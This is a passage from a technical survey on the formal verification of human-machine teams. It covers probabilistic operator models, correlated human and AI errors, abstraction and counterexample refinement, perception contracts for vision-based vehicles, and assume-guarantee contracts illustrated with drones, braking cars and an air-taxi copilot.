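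Many logics of knowledge describe ideal reasoners and are misleading about people. They usually include a rule that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not, so they cannot describe someone like the pilot above, who is unaware of not knowing. In these logics, people also know everything that follows from what they know. If the readings on three displays together imply that a sensor has frozen, an operator who knows those readings is modelled as knowing it immediately. Engineers also need evidence of which displays the operator read and believed, which a flight recorder does not capture.

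Wang and Pinto compared 12 groups of formal models. One could handle probabilities and three could handle knowledge or belief, but none could do both. An engineer who wants to calculate the probability that a pilot is lost without realising it would therefore have to develop a new kind of model or rely on simulation.

### Workload, fatigue and chance

A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and gives the probability of each next state. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses one to model the operator of a surveillance drone. The drone flies itself around a road network with six places to photograph, and the operator steers its camera. If an image is bad, the operator has the drone circle again. Circling takes 10 time units, and flying along each stretch of road takes 60. At three of the six places,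 the operator also chooses the next road.

Before each image, the operator's workload is low or high with a probability of 0.5 each. In the main version, the operator gets a good image with a probability of 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After ten images, fatigue multiplies both figures by 0.7. The overall chance of a good image is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85$$

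for a fresh operator and $0.7 \times 0.85 = 0.595$ for a tired one. If the chance is $p$, the drone makes $(1-p)/p$ extra circuits at each place on average. This comes to about 0.18 for the fresh operator and 0.68 for the tired one, or roughly 2 and 7 time units. Both are small beside a 60-unit stretch of road. That may be why fatigue changed the results less than the operator's choice of roads did.

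Feng and colleagues combined this model with one of the drone, giving about 60,000 states, and used a program to compute the best flight plans. On a mission to three of the places, the fastest plan took about 400 time units but entered danger zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units. A mission planner could use that trade-off if the probabilities were right. The study shows that the method works, but Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators. They call their numbers fictional, although the general trends match research on human performance.

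Realistic probabilities have to come from records of how operators behave. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), researchers recorded a person's commands in a simulator and computed a strategy that accounts for them. Such records are plentiful for routine choices but scarce for emergencies. The drone study's model could also mislead because it sets the workload by a coin toss, whatever the drone is doing. In practice, a failing battery raises the workload and calls for a decision, so operators make many of their most important decisions when they are busiest. An error rate averaged over the whole mission would then be too optimistic.

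Engineers who distrust their probabilities for the operator's choices can assume that the operator always makes the worst one. Feng and colleagues did this for the choice of roads. On the full route, such an operator could send the drone round one loop for ever. On the three-place mission, the expected time rose to about 3,500 units if the operator left no choices to the drone. A guarantee that holds under this assumption is strong, but few useful missions will have one.

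A less extreme method is to treat a probability as an unknown within a range. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) proves rules for checking such models, including one for showing that a result only rises, or only falls, as the unknown increases. For instance, the number of extra circuits the drone flies always falls as $p$ rises. If the engineers are confident that $p$ is at least 0.6, they need to check only $p = 0.6$.

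### Authority and responsibility

An operator's workload includes monitoring what others do. Neogi and colleagues describe an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one member of the team has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for the outcome. In Tempe, the operator was responsible for a car that the software drove. The responsible member has to monitor the other, so each mismatch adds work that may not appear on any list of duties. For example, an operator who performs three tasks and is also responsible for four of the machine's has seven tasks to attend to.

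The Penn State researchers simulated a day of 60 delivery flights by five drones and applied this rule by adding a monitoring task wherever authority and responsibility lay with different team members. If nobody noticed that one drone's battery had degraded, that drone would eventually take off without enough charge to finish its flight.

No form of monitoring was perfect, and monitoring added to the members' workload and to the information they had to exchange. If a battery check took two minutes, checking before each of the day's 60 flights would take two hours. When the workload rose, members put off monitoring until it was too late to help. Neogi and colleagues point out that a late delivery has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. Members under pressure are therefore likely to drop checks before other tasks.

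The members in this study were simulated, so it does not measure how attentive people are. It shows that even a diligent monitor can fail if the information arrives late or the wrong member has it. Neogi and colleagues also caution against concluding that people are simply bad at monitoring. The report that writers often cite for this view says that people are poor *passive* monitors. Airline crews address the problem partly with procedures that explicitly require monitoring. Designers could also remove some mismatches by letting the operator decide, for instance by requiring approval before each take-off, but approvals also take time.

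### When both miss the same case

Monitoring protects the team only if the operator catches what the machine misses. Suppose the machine misses one hazard in 1,000 and the operator misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that a fifth of the machine's misses are in conditions, such as fog, where the operator misses nine in ten, and that the operator still misses one in ten of the rest. The joint rate becomes

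$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times (0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = \frac{2.6}{10{,}000}$$

The team is 2.6 times worse than the independent calculation predicts. Testing the machine and the operator separately would not reveal this, as with the camera and operator who both missed people in dark clothing. The engineers would need to test the operator on the hazards that the machine missed. In normal operation, the machine would have to encounter about 100,000 hazards to miss 100. Replaying recorded hazards is faster, but operators who expect failures will watch more closely than they do at work.

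More generally, let $m(x)$ and $o(x)$ be the chances that the machine and the operator miss case $x$, and suppose they judge each case separately. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \overline{m}\,\overline{o} + \mathrm{Cov}(m, o)$$

where the bars mean averages over all cases. The covariance is positive when both find the same cases hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces this idea to research on software, in which teams of programmers who worked separately still made correlated mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Whether a given person and machine share their difficulties is something to measure.

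The few available measurements suggest that human and AI errors partly overlap. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images. Across 999 images, the correlation between people being right and any one model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. For this task, a person would be a more independent check on a model than a second model would. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in breast screening, lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It adds that, to its researchers' knowledge, standards for reporting on clinical AI do not cover whether the person and the AI fail on the same cases. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), assumptions of independence are common in research on human-AI collaboration.

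The machine can also *cause* the operator's error by giving bad advice, which the formula does not cover. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment where radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Their error rate therefore roughly tripled or quadrupled when the team most needed a second opinion. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having operators record their own judgement before seeing the advice should help with this, but would not help with fog.

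### Whether adding a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person with the AI 69%, and the person alone 55%.

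As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the findings, human-AI combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but did better than either alone when the person was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss, which left open whether newer AI would change these results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost all new. Combinations of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations did relatively better when the person and the AI had different parts of the task, which is encouraging for engineers who want to divide the work. The researchers call that finding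 exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The comparison with the better of the two is slightly harsh on combinations, because choosing the higher score in each experiment favours lucky scores.

Most of these experiments measure average performance, which is the larger problem for safety. In the example above, the team gave four fewer correct answers in every 100 than the AI would have given alone. The person might have corrected five of the AI's errors and changed nine of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the five errors would have caused collisions and the nine caused only needless stops, the team was safer with the person in it. Engineers who want to know whether an operator makes their team safer should therefore count the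 errors the operator corrects separately from those the operator introduces, and record how serious each one is.

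## Simplifying the machine and its surroundings without losing the guarantee

Engineers can simplify the model of the machine in the same way as the pilot model that allows any action at any time. They leave out detail, and where that detail would have determined the machine's next action, they let the model take any action the machine might take.

### When a model covers the real system

A transition system has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a relation $\rightarrow$ that lists which state can follow which. Engineers can describe both the real machine and its model this way. A simulation relation $R$ pairs each real state $s$ that the machine can reach with at least one model state $\hat{s}$, under three conditions:

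- Every real starting state has a partner among the model's starting states.
- Partners agree on every fact that the requirement mentions, such as whether the robot is touching someone.
- Whenever the machine can move, the model can make a matching move:

$$(s,\hat{s}) \in R \ \text{ and } \ s \rightarrow s' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{some } \hat{s}' \text{ has } \ \hat{s} \rightarrow \hat{s}' \ \text{ and } \ (s',\hat{s}') \in R$$

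Applying the third condition at each step shows that the model can match any run the machine makes. The model is then an over-approximation, because its traces include all of the machine's and usually some extra ones. If no run of the model includes contact with a person, no run of the machine does either. But a collision in the model may be a false alarm, since it may occur only in the extra runs.

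The conditions alone don't guarantee "eventually" requirements, because they require the model to match the machine's moves but allow the machine to stop. Suppose every run of the model ends in a delivery. A robot whose battery dies halfway has made only moves that the model can match, yet it never delivers. Engineers therefore also have to show that the real machine never gets stuck where the model would keep going.

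Requirements about what somebody *can* do, such as "the operator can always stop the robot", do not transfer either. The model may include a stop command that the real robot ignores in one of its modes. To prove that an override works, engineers also have to show that the machine can match the model's moves.

### Three zones and a false alarm

A supply robot starts 1 metre along a corridor and rolls forward 1 metre per step. It stops for good at a line painted at 5 metres. An operator is working at 9 metres. The program checks only whether the robot is on the line, so if somebody put the robot down at 6 metres, it would roll into the operator.

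An engineer reduces the nine positions to three zones. The model allows a move from one zone to another if at least one position in the first can lead to a position in the second.

| Zone | Positions (metres) | Possible next zones |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 to 3 | Entry, middle |
| Middle | 4 to 8 | Middle, operator |
| Operator | 9 | None |

A checking program reports a collision: entry, middle, operator. The engineer replays this run with the real positions and gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The robot never reaches 8 metres, the only position from which it could hit the operator, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because the middle zone lumps together positions on either side of the line. Splitting the zone there removes it:

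| Zone | Positions (metres) | Possible next zones |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 to 3 | Entry, approach |
| Approach | 4 to 5 | Approach |
| Beyond the line | 6 to 8 | Beyond the line, operator |
| Operator | 9 | None |

No path now leads from the entry to the operator, and the proof is complete with four zones instead of nine positions.

In counterexample-guided refinement, the engineer checks a coarse model and replays any counterexample on the detailed description. If the counterexample also occurs there, it is a real fault. If it doesn't, it is a false alarm, and the engineer splits the states that caused it and checks the model again. This loop can be long because a coarse model often produces many false alarms. *NeuroAbs* (2026) addresses this for chip designs by stripping each counterexample down to the part that causes the violation, so that one refinement can remove a whole set of them.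 If there are infinitely many states, the loop may never finish.

The zones also produce a false alarm about progress. A robot that moves from 1 to 2 metres is still in the entry zone, so the model includes a run in which it stays there forever. The property "the robot eventually reaches the line" therefore fails in the model, although the real robot gets there in four steps. The engineer can exclude the endless run by assuming that the robot always leaves the zone, but the proof then depends on the robot's battery and motor working.

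The safety proof itself depends on the robot stopping at the line. If the robot can slide a metre further on a wet floor, it can reach the operator, and the collision that the engineer dismissed is real.

### Continuous motion with discrete modes

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete modes. Rushby's autopilot model needed only the modes, but whether a car stops before an obstacle depends on its distance and speed as well as its mode (coasting or braking).

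One common method tracks boxes of states instead of single states. Suppose a car is 40 to 42 metres from an obstacle and coasting at a steady 9 to 10 m/s. Half a second later it is 35 to 37.5 metres away. The new box contains every state the car could be in, along with some impossible ones, such as being 35 metres away at 9 m/s. A car at that speed could have got no closer than 35.5 metres. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains that repeating the calculation gives a sound over-approximation of everywhere the system can go. Because each box is calculated from the last, the region of impossible states tends to grow, and a later box may reach the obstacle even when no real car would.

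Modes add branches when a single box contains more than one of them. If the car starts to brake at 36 metres, the box from 35 to 37.5 metres contains both braking and coasting cars, and the program has to follow both. Splitting the box at 36 metres gives each piece a single mode, much as splitting the middle zone at the line separated the robots that stop from those that roll on. However, the program then has more boxes to process.

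### Replacing the camera with an error bound

Engineers can write equations for a car's brakes, but nobody has an equation for what a camera will show in fog or what a neural network will output from that image. Engineers therefore replace the camera and network with a simpler model.

The simplest replacement for the network is a bound on its error. Suppose the estimated distance to an obstacle is always within 2 metres of the true distance, and the car brakes when the estimate is 30 metres or less. The car then starts to brake by the time it is 28 metres from the obstacle. If it needs 25 metres to stop, it is safe for any error within the bound.

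*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls a bound of this kind a perception contract and sets two requirements for it. Every real estimate must fall within the bound (conformance), and the controller must keep the car safe for every estimate within it (correctness). Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion, but they can usually only test conformance, and only in the conditions they have thought of.

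Miao and colleagues also used the idea in reverse. Their software worked out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acted on the most dangerous one. This made 33 of 45 unsafe simulated cruise-control scenarios safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 stayed unsafe because the bound, learned from data, did not cover every real error.

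### Replacing the camera with a table of probabilities

A bound has to be wide enough for the worst misreading, however rare, and may then be too wide for any controller to cope with. A table of error probabilities avoids this. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They ran its network on 11,108 images and counted the answers:

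| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

At each step, the model draws an estimate from the table, passes it to the controller and moves the aircraft. A program can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The size of the table depends on how many headings and positions the engineers distinguish, so the method works for a network of any size.

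Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are representative, independent samples and that conditions do not change. The model also draws a new error independently at every step, whereas a shadow on the taxiway could make the network misread frames for several seconds. Suppose the network misreads one frame in ten and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance of this in a given set of three consecutive frames is one in 1,000 if the errors are independent, but about one in ten if every error lasts for three frames.

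The zero in the table is also risky. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. A model that rules out this mistake omits something the real system might do, so it is no longer an over-approximation.

Averaging over different conditions can mislead too. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the taxiway images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Over 40 steps, the worst-case chance of straying too far from the centre line was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table for all the images gave 30.7%, about ten times the figure for bright light and just over half the figure for the dark. Using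 one table is equivalent to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next.

To allow for limited data, engineers can replace each probability with a range. If a network is right in 180 of 200 images, its true accuracy is probably between about 85% and 94%, and the checking program assumes whichever values are worst for safety. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, using a simulated robot that steers to a waypoint from noisy estimates. Their model covered everything they had recorded the robot doing, but the robot made only about a fifth of the transitions in the model. For the same robot, reducing the width of the squares into which the model divided the floor from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore reflect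 a coarse model, and engineers should try refining the model before they redesign the machine.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes a change of controller from a change of environment. A new controller may take the aircraft to different parts of the taxiway, but the error rates at each position stay the same, so the table remains valid. A new environment can change the error rates, and the guarantee then holds only if the new rates still fall within the ranges.

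### A study of emergency braking

A third replacement is a small network that generates the images the camera might produce, so that a program can check the real perception network on all of them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The car's network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car would stop in time from each one.

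| Images | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The program first simulated many runs from each cell and marked the cell unsafe if any run failed. Some of these cells presumably start too close and too fast for any brakes to help. For the rest, it computed boxes forwards from the start and split them where necessary. Of the 6,536 greyscale proofs, 3,774 also used a search backwards from the collision to show that the car could not reach any state leading to one. The greyscale work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. In the colour version, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

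These results are strong, but they apply to a car that sees generated images. No proof connects the generator to a real camera, and the researchers trained their own generator on simulated frames. The greyscale result, the only complete one, also relies on an older, less faithful generator. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out frames, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.823 for the new colour generator.

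The perception network also involved a trade-off between accuracy and ease of proof. In about ten hours of computing, the program verified 120 cells with a small network whose average error was 0.38 metres, but only ten with a much larger one whose error was 0.17 metres. A developer who chose a network because it was easier to verify could end up with a car that perceives its surroundings less accurately.

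### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a general rule for when a result about a model applies to a real system:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The braking study can illustrate the rest.

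| Symbol | Meaning | In the braking study |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | The model | Equations of motion, with generated images in place of the camera |
| $x$ | Material from the design stage | Training images and trained networks |
| $\hat{G}$ | The guarantee proved on the model | The modelled car stops in time from the 6,536 cells |
| $w$ | The real system | A real car with a real camera |
| $e$ | The conditions it meets | The light, weather and road on the day |
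| $u$ | The combination $(w, e, m, x)$ | All of the above together |
| $A$ | The assumption | The model allows for every image the camera can produce and for how the brakes behave |
| $G$ | The guarantee in the world | The real car stops in time from those cells |

If $A$ is false, the real car might still stop in time, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. The rule doesn't help engineers find unnoticed assumptions, so they can apply it correctly to an incomplete list and still be wrong.

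Li and colleagues also collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They tagged each assumption by what it concerned, and because some concerned several things, there were 637 tags in total. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the tags, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Human behaviour was among the rarest tags.

The figure for perception is worrying, because a missed pedestrian can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. The figure may be slightly too low, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad tag for abstraction. The scarcity of assumptions about people is weaker evidence of neglect, because they deliberately excluded research on human interaction from the survey.

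Many of the safety guarantees also held only for particular starting states, which matters for teams that hand control back and forth. For example, a proof that a drone is safe if it starts from a steady hover does not apply when a pilot returns control to the drone during a steep descent.

### Recording and testing assumptions

According to *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, one advantage of formal models is that they force engineers to state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the surroundings. Evidence must be able to refute these assumptions, so Li and colleagues excluded phrases such as "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey. They recommend stating limits on sensor noise, delay and lost data, along with the lowest acceptable detection rate, and showing how the guarantee changes as those limits tighten or relax.

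Guarantees that rely on data need two separate risks:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\Pr_{\text{runs}}[\text{safe}] \geq 1-\alpha\big] \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that a run goes wrong, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the engineers happened to collect misleading data. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, they can be 95% confident that at least 999 runs in 1,000 are safe. This guarantee doesn't cover changes in conditions after they collected the data.

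One direct test is to record the real machine and check that the model allows every move it makes. A single recorded move from the approach zone to beyond the line would refute the corridor model. For new environments, Peper and colleagues propose estimating the probability that the new error rates fall within the model's ranges. This probability was between 65% and 78% for four datasets from the original conditions, and zero for ten from altered ones. But they left out mild changes, whose correct classification was unclear, and they reported the median over all the squares, which could be high even if the assumption fails in a few squares next to a barrier.

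Some assumptions fail only on real equipment. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robotic arm with 20 formal requirements, designed to grasp space debris. Tests on a physical rig exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

A useful record says how far each assumption can slip before the proof fails. For the car that brakes at an estimated 30 metres, it might begin like this:

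| Assumption | Test | Proof fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance | Compare it with laser measurements in each kind of weather | The error exceeds 5 metres |
| The car stops within 25 metres | Brake on wet roads with a full load | It needs more than 28 metres |
| The operator hands over control at least 28 metres from any obstacle | Check records of past handovers | The handover comes within 25 metres |

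Each limit in the last column is valid only if the other assumptions hold. An error of 4 metres and a stopping distance of 27 metres are both within their limits, but together they are unsafe, because the car might not start to brake until it is 26 metres from the obstacle and would then hit it. Engineers who give these assumptions to different teams to test first need to divide the 30 metres between the assumptions.

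## Dividing a team requirement between the human and the machine

For the braking car, engineers could allow the camera an error of up to 3 metres and the brakes a stopping distance of up to 26 metres, which leaves 1 metre to spare. The camera and brake teams could then work separately. Engineers can divide a requirement between a machine and its operator in the same way, but they can't build the operator to a specification.

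### Contracts and how they combine

A contract $(A, G)$ pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard account, in which both $A$ and $G$ are sets of runs.

Suppose a delivery drone meets an obstacle that it can't fly around, so it must hand control to its pilot. Three numbers describe each run: the wind speed $w$ in metres per second, the warning $t$ that the autopilot gives, in seconds before the drone would hit the obstacle, and the time $m$ still left when the pilot takes control. The team requirement is that in wind of up to 10 m/s, the pilot takes control with at least two seconds left. The engineers divide it like this:

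| Member | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | $w \leq 10$ | $t \geq 8$ |
| Pilot | $t \geq 6$ | $m \geq 2$ |

In a wind of 14 m/s, the autopilot's contract requires nothing of it. Saturation makes this explicit by adding to the guarantee every run in which the assumption is false:

$$(A,\ G) \ \longrightarrow\ (A,\ G \cup \neg A)$$

The autopilot's saturated guarantee is "$t \geq 8$ or $w > 10$". *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) points out that saturation does not change which components fulfil a contract or which surroundings suit it. Saturation simplifies the algebra, because a component now breaks its contract exactly when a run falls outside its guarantee.

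| Wind | Warning | Time left | Autopilot's contract | Pilot's contract | Team requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 9 s | 4 s | Kept | Kept | Met |
| 8 m/s | 3 s | 0 s | Broken | Kept, as the warning was too short | Broken |
| 8 m/s | 9 s | 1 s | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| 14 m/s | 3 s | 0 s | Kept, as the wind was too strong | Kept, as the warning was too short | Does not apply |

Composition gives the contract for the two members together. For saturated contracts,

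$$G = G_1 \cap G_2 \qquad\qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2)\ \cup\ \neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$$

The second part of $A$ adds the runs in which a member broke its contract, since the surroundings are not responsible for those. The only runs outside $A$ are like the one in the last row, where both members kept their contracts but an assumption failed.

If the wind is at most 10 m/s and both members keep their contracts, the warning is at least eight seconds. The pilot needs six, so the pilot takes control with at least two seconds left. The exact composed contract is harder to read because it still includes the warning time and the runs in which a member broke its contract. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that replaces the exact result with a slightly looser contract about outside variables only. For the drone this is $(w \leq 10,\ m \geq 2)$, the original team requirement.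 Engineers can also work backwards, with an operation called the quotient, to find the contract of a missing component.

Refinement determines when one contract can safely replace another. With both contracts saturated,

$$(A', G') \preceq (A, G) \quad\text{when}\quad A' \supseteq A \ \text{ and }\ G' \subseteq G$$

The replacement must work in at least the same conditions and guarantee at least as much. An update that gives nine seconds' warning in winds of up to 12 m/s refines the autopilot's contract, but one that gives 12 seconds' warning and only works in winds of up to 8 m/s does not. An update that gives seven seconds' warning doesn't refine the contract either, even though the pilot needs only six and the team would still meet its requirement. The engineers could rewrite the autopilot's contract to accept that update, but this would leave only one second of the two-second margin,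 which they may want later for a slower pilot.

### When each member relies on the other

In the drone example, the pilot relies on the autopilot, and the autopilot relies only on the weather. Members of a team often rely on each other. Suppose a piloted aircraft and a drone work on opposite sides of a line. The pilot's contract is to stay on one side if the drone stays on the other, and the drone's contract is the reverse. If both cross the line, both assumptions are false, so neither has broken its contract. Let $p$ and $d$ mean that the pilot and the drone keep to their own sides. Then

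$$(d \rightarrow p) \wedge (p \rightarrow d)$$

is true when $p$ and $d$ are both false. The Uber car and its operator in Tempe relied on each other in much this way.

In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) prove exactly when contracts of this kind together guarantee the requirement for the whole system. One condition is that a member who meets its own requirement always satisfies what the others assume about it. The other is that there is no loop when arrows are drawn from each member to every member whose assumption it could break.

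The pilot and drone fail the second condition. If the designers made it physically impossible for the drone to cross the line, the drone's arrow would disappear, which would remove the loop.

Writing contracts for groups can create a loop of dependencies. Suppose pilot 1 relies on drone 1, and drone 2 relies on pilot 2, so there is no loop. If the engineers write one contract for "the pilots" and another for "the drones", each group now relies on the other. A fault in drone 1 makes the pilots' assumption false, which excuses pilot 2 as well as pilot 1. Pilot 2's lapse then excuses the drones. Engineers should therefore be wary of writing a single contract for a whole crew.

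A time delay can make mutual reliance sound. Let each member guarantee to stay on its own side for one step longer than the other has done so:

$$\text{assumption holds up to step } k \ \Rightarrow\ \text{guarantee holds up to step } k+1$$

Both start on their own sides. If both have stayed there up to step $k$, both assumptions hold up to $k$, so both guarantees hold up to $k+1$. By induction, neither ever crosses. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites a 1981 version of this argument.

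In continuous time there is no next step, and ordinary contracts can fail without anyone breaking them first. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give an example, simplified here. A component's output $x$ starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the cube root of its input. If the input stays at zero, so does the output. Now connect the output back to the input, so that $\dot{x} = \sqrt[3]{x}$. The output can stay at zero for ever, but after $s$ seconds it can also be

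$$x = \left(\tfrac{2s}{3}\right)^{3/2}$$

In this second solution, the output leaves zero immediately. There is no first moment at which the component broke its contract, because at every later moment its input had already left zero. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that this problem does not arise if each guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption it depends on.

The paper also shows that a margin can serve the same purpose. Suppose the drone guarantees to stay at least 50 metres from the line and can shift by at most 10 metres per jump, while the pilot assumes only that the drone stays at least 30 metres away. If the pilot's guarantee has a similar margin, ordinary contracts are enough.

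Induction needs a sound starting point, which a mid-flight handover may not provide. It also fails for requirements that something eventually happen. If the pilot and the drone must each land once the other has landed, both can circle until they run out of fuel without violating either requirement. Requiring one of them to land by a fixed time, whatever the other does, removes the deadlock.

Proofs about individual components can be much smaller than a proof about the whole system. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for a fact about each component that is true at the start and stays true after every step the component takes. Together, these facts prove the whole system safe. Dardik and Kang used the method on a MongoDB database protocol that was too complex for existing automatic tools, although they had to do some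 of the work by hand.

### A pilot, an automated copilot and a faulty sensor

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) wrote contracts for an air taxi with a human pilot and an automated copilot. They took the pilot's and copilot's duties from Crew Resource Management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. For example, the copilot must wait for the pilot to acknowledge what it reports, and the pilot makes the final decisions.

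In the first scenario, tall buildings interfere with the aircraft's GPS. The aircraft also has a lidar and an inertial sensor, and the copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. The copilot tells the pilot that the GPS looks wrong, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. In the second scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS, works out routes to other landing sites, and presents the best route with reasons for choosing it. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

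The researchers modelled the pilot as a component with guarantees of its own. The main one was to respond to every alert, one step after it appears:

$$\text{pilot answers at step } k \iff \text{copilot reported the sensor unreliable at step } k-1$$

An answer is either "agree" or "disagree". The copilot had to keep using the same sensor unless the pilot agreed that it was unreliable and another was available. Let $a_k$ be the sensor in use at step $k$ and $r_k$ the sensor that the copilot recommends:

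$$a_k = \begin{cases} r_{k-1} & \text{if } r_{k-1} \text{ exists and the pilot agrees at step } k \text{ that } a_{k-1} \text{ is unreliable} \\ a_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A normal run looks like this:

| Step | GPS | Copilot recommends | Pilot's answer | Sensor in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reliable | GPS | None | GPS |
| 1 | Unreliable | Lidar | None | GPS |
| 2 | Unreliable | Lidar | Agrees | Lidar |

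The team property is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot has disagreed with the copilot, that sensor was reliable one step earlier, or no sensor was reliable one step earlier. Step 1 in the table satisfies this property because the GPS was reliable at step 0.

To see why the property follows, suppose the GPS is in use and unreliable at step $k$, and was already unreliable at step $k-1$, when another sensor was reliable. The property then requires the pilot to have disagreed.

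1. The copilot reported the GPS unreliable at step $k-1$, so the pilot answers at step $k$.
2. The copilot must recommend a reliable sensor when there is one, so $r_{k-1}$ exists and is not the GPS.
3. If the GPS was not in use at step $k-1$, the aircraft could have switched to it only on the copilot's recommendation, which step 2 rules out. The GPS was therefore already in use.
4. If the pilot had agreed, the copilot would have switched to $r_{k-1}$. It did not, so the pilot disagreed.

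A program called AGREE proved this and eight other properties of the team model. Some of the eight add little. One is that the pilot responds to alerts, which repeats the pilot's guarantee. Three others are that none of the GPS, the lidar and the inertial sensor can ever be the only reliable sensor. These follow from the definition, because a sensor counts as reliable only when another agrees with it. Two sensors that are wrong in the same way would both count as reliable.

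### Checking the copilot's software

The proof about the team depends on the copilot's software meeting its guarantees. The researchers had written the copilot as if-then rules in Soar, a system for modelling human-like reasoning. They built a translator from Soar to the language of nuXmv, a model checker (a program that searches a model for violations of a specification). They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario, with up to 67 steps each, and 26 on the aborted landing, with up to 140 steps each.

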